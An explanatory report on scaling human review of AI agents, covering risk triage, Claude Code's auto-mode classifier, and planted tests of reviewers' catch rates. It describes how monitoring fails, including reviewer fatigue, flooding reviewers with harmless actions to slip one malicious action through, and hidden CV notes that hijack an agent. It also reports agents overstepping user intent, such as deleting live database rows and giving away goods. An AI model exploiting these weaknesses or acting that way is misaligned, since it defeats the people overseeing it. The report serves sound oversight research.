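# Scaling human review of AI agents with parallel, on-call reviewers

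## Why human review falls behind automated agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. In human review, a person checks an agent's action, plan or result and usually approves or blocks it. Companies rely on these reviews to catch serious mistakes before they happen or soon afterwards. But agents can take hundreds of actions in the time a person needs to check one carefully. One proposed remedy is to keep many reviewers on call, divide each review among several of them, and promise a response time, as cloud-computing companies promise server availability.

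### What agents do and what a reviewer sees

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that plan and carry out interactions in open-ended settings, such as phoning someone or buying goods online. Unlike a chatbot, which exchanges text with its user, an agent deals directly with the outside world, such as a flight-booking site. Agents can also work from vague instructions, which ordinary software can't. Most recent agents run on language models and act by issuing commands to tools, which are other pieces of software such as a database or a payment service.

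*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, with orders to stock it, set prices and make a profit. Claude found drinks that the staff wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. By the end of the month, the machine had lost money. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A person assigned to approve each giveaway would presumably have stopped it from giving away the PlayStation.

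*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that testing cannot find all such faults, because agents work without step-by-step instructions and nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions they might take. Some of the checking has to happen while the agent runs, but agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its companion report on agents calls it impossible for people to approve each action once the chains grow long. Zach Maybury, technology chief of the betting company DraftKings, told a conference in June 2026 that "we will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops" (Oreskovic, *How to run a company*, 2026).

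How much a reviewer can catch depends on what the software displays. It may show a single action to allow or refuse, such as a command to delete a database table; a plan, before the agent has done anything; or the full record of a task, with the agent's written reasoning, every step and often screenshots. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a reviewer who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command, such as the right kind of payment to the wrong account, while one who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) attributes this gap partly to habit.

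A full record of an agent's work is hard to review because it includes everything. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for agents that browse the web. In one session, the task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In a later controlled study, 12 employees of a large technology firm judged finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers. With the ordinary record, they took 233 seconds on average and were right 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A redesigned display with a checklist of requirements helped them find errors sooner but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. It also made them more confident, especially when they had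 accepted a wrong answer.

The study had only twelve participants and set a soft limit of five minutes per task, so its figures give only a rough idea of scale. Checking an agent's work properly takes minutes, and reviewers who spend that time will still get a fair share of cases wrong.

### Before, during or after

Reviews also differ in when they happen. In a blocking review, the agent waits for the verdict before it acts. In monitoring, the agent carries on while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. In an after-the-fact review, the person inspects finished work, sometimes in batches. Products can combine these approaches. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

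Checking an action afterwards is enough when someone can undo it. A manager who finds a badly labelled file can relabel it, but nobody can unsend an email to 5,000 customers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes reporting an irreversible step only after taking it as "notification rather than control". Monitoring can prevent harm, but only if the watcher notices the bad step and reacts before the agent completes it.

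Only a blocking review gives a person a dependable chance to refuse. It is also the only kind that makes the agent wait, so a slow answer is most disruptive there.

### Latency and throughput

Human review can be slow because of high latency or low throughput. Latency is the time from a request for review to the verdict, and throughput is the number of reviews that people complete per hour. A team can have high throughput and still have high latency, like a post office that handles a million letters a day but takes a week to deliver each one. Throughput is mostly what matters for checks done after an agent has acted, because the team can finish Monday's reviews on Tuesday without making any agent wait. Blocking reviews, in which the agent waits for the verdict, also need low latency.

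Hiring more reviewers raises throughput but only partly reduces latency. If one reviewer completes 15 reviews an hour, ten complete 150. Any queue also shrinks, so requests wait less before someone picks them up. But once a reviewer opens a case that takes four minutes, nine idle colleagues can't shorten it unless the case can be split into parts that several people can check at the same time.

Latency can be divided further into stages that need different remedies. First, the system alerts a person, who has to notice the alert. The reviewer then has to find out what the agent was trying to do, what it has done so far and what it now proposes. After the reviewer decides, the system sends the decision back and the agent resumes.

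Alerting a reviewer takes a second if they are at a screen waiting for work, and all night if they are asleep. Sending a verdict back is nearly instant, provided that the agent's software has saved where it stopped. The time a reviewer needs to understand the case is harder to reduce. Mitchell and colleagues list what an overseer must hold in mind at each decision, including the agent's goals, current state, earlier actions and multi-step plan, and add that current interfaces do little to help. One participant in the Magentic-UI studies complained that it was hard to go back and catch up after missing a moment. Every new reviewer has to learn the case from the start. If that takes two minutes, and each of four people has to understand the whole case, they cannot reach a verdict in under two minutes however they divide the decision.

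Telling reviewers to hurry is an easy but poor way to cut latency. Overly frequent or time-pressured requests can lower review quality, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), and too much oversight takes away the efficiency that made the agent worth using.

### A four-sentence proposal

The idea of an on-call crowd of reviewers came up in November 2024 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, at the launch of HumanLayer, a tool that lets agents ask people for approval. According to *Launch HN*, its founder, who posts as dhorthy, had been building agents for data teams and wanted them to take over chores such as deleting unused database tables. Customers didn't want an AI system working unsupervised in their live databases, so the agent had to get approval in Slack, a workplace chat service, before it deleted anything. HumanLayer turned that step into a product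 that sends approval requests through Slack, email and other channels.

In a follow-up comment, dhorthy said the next big problem seemed to be that an agent might have to wait hours or days for a person to reply, which most software for building agents handled badly. The suggested fix was to send the request, save the agent's working text and, when the reply arrived, match it to the right agent, add it to the saved text and restart the agent. These steps let an agent resume after a long wait but don't shorten the wait.

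A user named soheil replied that there would be no problem to solve with an unlimited number of people who worked as quickly as a computer, so perhaps that was the thing to build. soheil suggested dividing the problem into chunks that many people could solve in parallel, and crowdsourcing the platform so that people were always available "with a very high SLA, just like cloud servers are today". An SLA, or service-level agreement, is a contract in which a provider commits to a standard of service.

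The whole proposal is four sentences in a comment thread, not a worked-out design. It leaves open who the reviewers would be, how a stranger would know whether a company still needs a given table, who would pay people to wait, and what happens when two reviewers disagree. But its two suggestions do address the two slow stages of a review. Having people already waiting cuts the time it takes to alert someone, and splitting the review into parallel chunks might cut the time spent reading and deciding. HumanLayer sent questions to people the customer already had, such as the head of data, whereas in soheil's version the platform would also supply the reviewers.

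Neither half was entirely new, since researchers in real-time crowdsourcing had paid people to wait for tasks more than a decade earlier. On-call help for agents is also now on offer. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, has published a launch notice for Humwork, which advertises a human expert for a stuck agent in under 30 seconds. But helping an agent that has asked for advice is easier than policing one that hasn't, and reaching a reviewer quickly doesn't guarantee a sound verdict.

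### What a guarantee promises

The cloud comparison depends on the service guarantee, a promise to respond to a stated share of requests within a stated time, often with a penalty if the provider falls short. A guarantee of "95% of requests started within 60 seconds" means that reviewers must open at least 95 of every 100 requests within a minute of their arrival, but it doesn't limit how long the rest can wait.

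A promise about the average wait would be weaker. If reviewers open nine out of ten requests immediately and the tenth after five minutes, the average wait is only 30 seconds, but the provider has still broken its guarantee because reviewers started only 90% of the requests within a minute.

The guarantee covers only the time until a review has started, which is when a reviewer opens the case, and not the time until the verdict. A provider that is short of reviewers still has a reason to rush them, since a reviewer who finishes one case sooner can open the next one sooner. To work out when the agent can continue, the customer has to add the length of the review to the guaranteed wait.

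### An invented company

The rest of this report uses an invented company as an example. Its agents take 24,000 actions an hour. Its software lets most of them through and holds 120 an hour for a person to review. Each review takes one person 4 minutes. This is close to the average in the Magentic-UI study, although people there judged whole finished tasks, and reviewing a single held payment might be faster. The company wants reviewers to start on 95% of the held actions within 60 seconds.

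The agents take 400 actions a minute. If a person spent just ten seconds on each action, the company would need 67 people reviewing without a break. At four minutes per action, it would need 1,600. Holding only one action in 200 for review reduces the load to an average of two requests a minute.

One reviewer can't keep up with 120 requests an hour. At four minutes each, that person completes 15 reviews in the first hour and leaves 105 waiting. An agent that asks for approval at the end of that hour will wait about seven hours for an answer. Eight reviewers working without a break could complete 120 reviews an hour, but a request could still arrive when all eight are busy.

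Even if the company meets its target, a reviewer who opens a request at 60 seconds reaches a verdict about five minutes after the agent asked. In that time, the company's agents take roughly 2,000 other actions.

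## Choosing which actions wait for a person

Reviewing all of the invented company's actions, even at 15 seconds each, would require 100 reviewers on duty at all times. With 40-hour weeks, that means 420 employees, not counting cover for holidays. In 15 seconds, a reviewer can read a command but can rarely find out why the agent proposed it.

Those 100 people would probably also stop paying close attention. Each would see 240 actions an hour, and if one action in 1,000 were bad, they would see a bad one about every four hours. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, and the agents' changes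 didn't get smaller, so easier work doesn't seem to explain the rise in approvals.

People may take even less care over an agent's actions than over its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who knew of none.

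Others turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code in June 2026 had written a rule pre-approving some commands, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything.

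More review can therefore make a system less safe, at least in theory. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. When the software sent this reviewer all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so these percentages don't carry over to real reviewers. But if real reviewers' attention declines similarly, each harmless action they review makes them more likely to miss a dangerous one later.

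### Sorting by harm, reversibility and novelty

The alternative is to sort the actions and have people review only a few of them. Nobody can rate 24,000 actions an hour by hand, so the company rates types of action in advance, and software matches each action to its type. For each type, the company asks how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it in time, and whether its agents have done similar actions before. The types have to include the details that change these answers, so a $15 refund to the card the customer paid with shouldn't share a type with a $15,000 refund to a new account.

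Fixed rules then clear the plainly routine types. An automated reviewer examines what the rules can't settle, clears most of it and holds the rest for a blocking review. People check some of the cleared actions later. For the invented company, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | Possible harm | Can someone undo it? | New to the agents? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel a support ticket | Low | Yes | No | Rule clears it |
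| Refund $15 to the original card | Low | Usually | No | Automated reviewer clears it; a person checks a batch later |
| Email 5,000 customers | High | No | No | Person reviews it first |
| Pay $9,000 to a new supplier | High | Rarely | Yes | Person reviews it first |
| Change settings on an unfamiliar system | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Person reviews it first |

The company should hold any action that could do serious harm and that nobody could undo, along with any unfamiliar action that isn't clearly harmless. It shouldn't average the three ratings, because familiarity could then offset irreversibility, and agents that have sent a hundred bulk emails still can't recall the next one.

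Sometimes it's easier to make an action reversible than to have someone review it first. If deleted files stay in a recycle folder for a week, or emails wait ten minutes before being sent, someone can still correct a mistake, and a later check may be enough.

Reasonable people will disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had an AI model rate the same 125 actions, many of them deliberately ambiguous, while playing three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer rated 45 as safe and the pragmatic one rated 87. Real people might agree more or less than that, but a company that wants consistent ratings needs to give reviewers written examples, not just a vague instruction to "hold risky actions."

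Rating actions one by one also misses dangers that come from combining them. *Agent-Native Applications* gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends a message outside the company. Either step may be fine alone, but together they may leak data. The software that sorts actions therefore needs to take into account what the agent did earlier in the task.

### From half a percent to a queue

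Suppose fixed rules clear 21,600 of the company's 24,000 actions an hour. The automated reviewer examines the other 2,400 and holds one in 20, so people review 120 actions an hour, or 0.5% of the total.

A small increase in that share can create long delays. Ten reviewers can complete 150 reviews an hour, so they fall behind if the company holds more than 0.625% of its actions. If the share doubles to 1%, 240 requests arrive and the backlog grows by 90 every hour. An agent that asks for approval at the end of the first hour will wait about 36 minutes, and one that asks at the end of an eight-hour shift will wait nearly five hours. A slightly more cautious automated reviewer would be enough to cause this, even if the agents behaved no worse.

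Reviewers can check some actions in batches instead of through the queue. Checking 40 similar refunds one at a time, at four minutes each, takes two hours and 40 minutes. If a reviewer can learn the refund policy in two minutes and then check each refund in 30 seconds, the batch takes 22 minutes. Seeing similar cases side by side may also expose patterns, such as five refunds to one account. But the reviewer must check the batch while someone can still undo the actions, so a weekly check is too infrequent for files that the system erases after three days.

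When there are too many actions to review even in batches, people can check a random sample. This can show how often the sorting goes wrong, but most individual mistakes remain uncorrected.

### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode is a working example of automated first-pass review. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, each action goes through a fixed order of checks. Claude Code first applies the user's rules for allowing, refusing or asking about particular actions, although it suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program. It then approves most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder. A second AI model, called the classifier, checks nearly everything else.

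In the checks that Claude Code sends itself, the classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has opened. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, and that a web page might contain instructions meant to manipulate the classifier.

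By default, the classifier blocks actions such as downloading and running code, sending sensitive data elsewhere, releasing software to live systems and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It lets the agent install software that the project already lists. Users can add limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push" to stop the agent from uploading code. The classifier rereads the conversation for these limits each time it checks an action, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session.

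When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task, usually without involving a person. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run, the action stays blocked and Claude keeps working.

False alarms therefore do little harm, because the agent usually just tries something else. The invented company sends every doubtful action to a person, so each false alarm takes four minutes of someone's time.

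In the early version of auto mode, the classifier had two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reasoned more carefully about whatever the first had flagged, and cut that figure to 0.4%. But the share of bad actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it.

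If the company's automated reviewer had the same false-alarm rates, the quick stage alone would send people about 200 harmless actions out of the 2,400 it examined each hour. Both stages together would send about ten. The second stage would save roughly 13 hours of reviewers' time every hour, but it would let more bad actions through.

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026 and made it generally available in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August it became the default for new sessions on several paid plans. It is now the default on every plan when a person runs Claude Code in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Sessions start in manual mode if they run unattended or if the organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Users who have chosen a different default can keep it. In a controlled comparison, auto mode stopped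 far more dangerous commands than people did, but Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

The company could also ask people to approve an agent's plan once, instead of holding each action for approval. In Claude Code, people reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions, which seems to support this approach.

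But the gap doesn't show that users catch more mistakes in plans. Most single actions are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Refusing a plan also means something different from refusing an action. The option to refuse a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell Claude what to change, so someone who likes most of a plan but wants a different file name may count as having rejected it.

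A plan also covers many actions. If users had a 3% chance of objecting to each action independently, they would object to at least one action in 39% of 16-action plans. This could produce the whole gap in rejection rates even if users reviewed plans and actions with equal care. Real objections aren't independent, and nobody has published how many actions a typical plan contains, so this is only a possible explanation. Finding out whether users do take equal care would also require a record of which plans and actions were bad.

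Other evidence suggests that people often skim plans. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or passing through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later. One participant estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. *Waypoint* also cites HULA, a coding system whose users approved 82% of its plans, so reviewers don't always reject a large share of plans.

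Better displays may help. Felder and colleagues built a tool that shows a plan's assumptions and lets users comment on specific parts. In a study with 16 developers, users of the tool directed more of their changes at what the software should do and how to test it, but took longer.

Agents don't always follow an approved plan. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes software that carries out only the exact act a person approved. The invented company could similarly have a person approve the plan, let the agent take the steps it lists, and hold any serious step that departs from it for a person to review. For a payment, the plan would have to specify the account and the amount.

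### Tiers, checkpoints and workload limits

Most current guidance recommends sorting actions by risk. *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes three tiers. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own, inform an operator when they take medium-risk actions, and wait for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway that the agent's requests must pass through, so that the agent can't choose its own tier.

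AWS also says a reviewer should receive a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the agent has done. The reasoning can save time, but Anthropic hides it from its classifier in case it sways the decision. It can sway people too, so it may be safer to show them the action and its effects first. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends making consequences and reversibility clearer, and letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent that isn't allowed to delete a table may try to empty it instead.

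Besides preset checkpoints, reviews can come from agents that ask for help when they are unsure, and from the software that coordinates them, which can call for a person when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. A company that plans only for its checkpoints will underestimate how much review work there is.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends limiting each reviewer's workload, with a separate limit for each level of risk and period of time. It suggests tracking how long requests have waited, how many approvals each person gives per hour, how long they spend on each and how often they overrule the agent. If the work exceeds the limit, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The paper also suggests reserving some decisions for people even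 when software could make them, so that reviewers keep their skills.

The guidance doesn't give a specific limit. At four minutes per review, 15 reviews an hour would leave the invented company's reviewers no time to rest or to think longer about a hard case. A limit of 12 would leave each reviewer 12 free minutes an hour, and ten reviewers could still handle 120 requests an hour. To find out whether 12 is low enough, the company would have to check whether its reviewers catch fewer bad actions as a shift goes on.

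Without a limit, an attacker could wear reviewers out. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that a surge in requests should automatically reduce what an agent may do, or require a second approver. Reducing the agent's permissions seems the better first response for an on-call service. A second approver might catch what a tired colleague misses, but would double the review work when the queue is longest.

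### Auditing the actions that nobody reviewed

One objection to this sorting is that the software doing it becomes the real overseer. In the example, people review 120 actions an hour, while the rules and the automated reviewer handle the other 23,880. People can refuse only the actions the software sends them, and even that review may be a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve requests without real scrutiny, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy specifies.

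The objection is largely right. People write the rules and set how cautious the automated reviewer is, but they don't see most of the results. The automated reviewer may also miss the same problems the agent misses, especially if both use similar AI models. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI judge is less useful when it tends to make the same errors as the system it evaluates.

The best response is to audit cleared actions at random, so that neither the agent nor the automated reviewer can predict which ones people will check. The auditors look for actions that the software should have held. If they find one, they can change the rule and search for similar cases. The sample has to include actions cleared by fixed rules, because a mistake in a rule affects every action it covers. It should also include some complete tasks, since steps that look harmless on their own may be harmful together.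 Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished task, why it happened and where someone could have intervened.

Auditing one cleared action in 1,000 would give the company about 24 audits an hour. At four minutes each, they would take 96 minutes of work each hour, or a little more than one and a half people at any time. After 125 hours, the auditors would have checked about 3,000 actions. If they found nothing wrong, and could be relied on to recognise a bad action, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than one cleared action in 1,000 was bad, which would still allow nearly 24 bad actions an hour.

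The company can get more from the same effort by auditing the types of action that could do the most harm more often, perhaps one payment in 20 and one file lookup in 10,000. But the rarest mistakes may never appear in a sample, and an auditor who sees only harmless actions gets little practice at spotting a bad one.

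## Measuring how many bad actions a reviewer catches

Holding 120 actions an hour for review makes the invented company safer only if its reviewers refuse the bad ones. Suppose six of the 120 are bad. Reviewers with a catch rate of 90% would approve a bad action about once every hour and 40 minutes. With a catch rate of 14%, they would approve about five an hour, and hiring more of them to shorten the queue would only speed up those approvals. Several reviewers checking the same action may catch more bad actions than one reviewer would, but how much more depends on their individual catch rates. So the company should measure how many bad actions single reviewers catch before it pays several to check each action.

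The company needs to measure a reviewer's false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate, because a reviewer who blocks everything catches every bad action. It can't rely on approval rates instead, because even a careful reviewer approves most requests.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, where an overseer gathers cues until they have enough evidence to step in. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. When a reviewer approves a bad payment, the company should find out which of these went wrong, because retraining the reviewer won't help if the screen never showed the account number.

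### Planting known bad actions

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of travellers' bags. Many countries require this system, called Threat Image Projection, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. A screener who spots a fake threat learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

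The invented company could do the same with its agents' actions. Someone writes a bad action, such as a $9,000 payment to an account number one digit away from the supplier's. The software puts it in the reviewer's ordinary queue, with the usual display and a believable history. It then records the reviewer's verdict and discards the action, so no money moves even if the reviewer approves it. To measure false alarms, the company can plant actions it knows are harmless, or have a second person recheck some of the real actions that reviewers blocked.

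Planting only a few bad actions gives a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If the true catch rate is p and the company plants n bad actions, the measured rate will fall within about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the true rate 19 times out of 20. Halving this margin takes four times as many planted actions. At a catch rate near 14%, 100 planted actions leave a margin of about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 21%. With 1,053 planted actions, the margin is about 2 points.

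Suppose the company adds six planted actions an hour to the 120 real ones. Reviewing them takes 24 minutes of reviewers' time each hour, and the ten reviewers together complete 100 tests in about 17 hours. But each reviewer sees a test only every 100 minutes, and needs 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to complete 100. The company can therefore learn fairly quickly whether the group is good at catching bad actions, but it takes much longer to learn which reviewers are.

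The result also depends on how hard the tests are. Nearly everyone who reads a command to erase a whole database will see the danger, while a wrong digit in an account number is easy to miss. The company could base its tests on past incidents and on the mistakes its auditors find among the actions that software cleared.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether people approving an agent's actions would catch a planted dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

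Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped six that it allowed. The other combinations follow from these totals:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
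| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. The testers caught only six of those 116 commands, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have caught 89.6% of all the commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers behind each figure or say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

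The 13.6% figure is not the catch rate of a review service. The testers were there to write code, the prompts interrupted them, and nobody had asked them to look out for dangerous commands. They also had no real project to lose, so some may have approved the command through carelessness and others because they guessed, correctly, that it could do no harm. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

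The study was also easier for auto mode than some real work, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on tasks where it was clear what the user wanted but not what the agent was allowed to touch. On those tasks, auto mode missed considerably more than the 17% Anthropic had reported earlier, largely because it didn't check file edits.

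Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted test because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

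### People who know they are checking

Unlike Anthropic's testers, a dedicated reviewer knows that the job is to find bad actions. The closest evidence on such reviewers comes from the three studies of Magentic-UI by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 participants.

In the first, participants ran three web tasks at once and checked the results as they went. They and the agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten, and the savings from annual aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

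In the second study, participants judged finished tasks with the help of three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist also took longest, at nearly nine minutes per task. Each kind of summary was used on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did badly because people often accepted a wrong answer when the agent's steps looked reasonable.

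In the third study, the controlled one, an improved version of this checklist barely changed accuracy. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with either display. Accuracy rose slightly because false alarms fell from two to none. With the checklist, participants took 230 seconds on average to catch an error, down from 271. When they missed one, their average confidence in their answer was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6.

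In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and about 6% of the 11 actions that the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

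Some of the misses are a matter of opinion. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 12 let it read private messages. A company that plants debatable actions partly measures whether its reviewers agree with it, so it needs to settle what counts as bad before it scores anyone.

These catch rates of 54% and 60% are far higher than 13.6%, probably in part because people were asked to check. But half of the answers in the third Magentic-UI study were wrong, and 39% of the actions in Yan's study went too far. Bad actions should be much rarer in a real queue, and people tend to miss a larger share of problems when there are fewer to find.

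People also do badly at catching hidden faults. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV steered the agent's recommendation. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, although 75.3% felt confident that they could spot AI risks. Technical specialists did worse than others in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. Habitually sceptical people did better. Participants were using the agents and hadn't been told to police them, so this result, like Anthropic's, doesn't measure how well dedicated reviewers perform. But it suggests that a reviewer who sees only the agent's account of a task is unlikely to catch an attack if the attacker has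 shaped that account.

### Why reviewers miss bad actions

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found signs of it in interviews with 17 experienced developers. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched agents in real time. When they reviewed finished code, many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed for anything odd and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the lines all "looked legit".

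Other developers were stricter, and one approved every line individually on serious projects. Interviews can't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. But the habit of trusting the agent on unfamiliar work is worrying for an on-call service, because most of the work its reviewers see will be unfamiliar to them.

Anchoring is a related problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Asking reviewers for a first judgement before showing them the agent's reasoning would add some time to each review, but planted tests could show whether reviewers catch enough additional bad actions to justify it.

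Reviewers' attention also fades over time. Gaube and colleagues say people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and warn that productivity targets can make matters worse by rewarding quick acceptance. Paying reviewers per review creates such a target, even if unintentionally. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that practitioners' monitoring varied with time, fatigue, how risky a task felt, and how much they trusted the agent. Planted tests spread across a shift can show when a reviewer's catch rate starts to drop and they need a break.

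Even alert people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. Sometimes the cause is little more than habit. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people can get used to pressing the button for "nothing there" and press it too soon. People reviewing an AI agent's actions may click "approve" too soon for the same reason.

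The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only one of the seven, bursts of trials with many targets and immediate feedback, raised detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms.

Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the work, as airport software does. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. In one version, the researchers mixed in another 50 trials that all contained a T and gave feedback after each of them. The students in that version found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no increase in false alarms.

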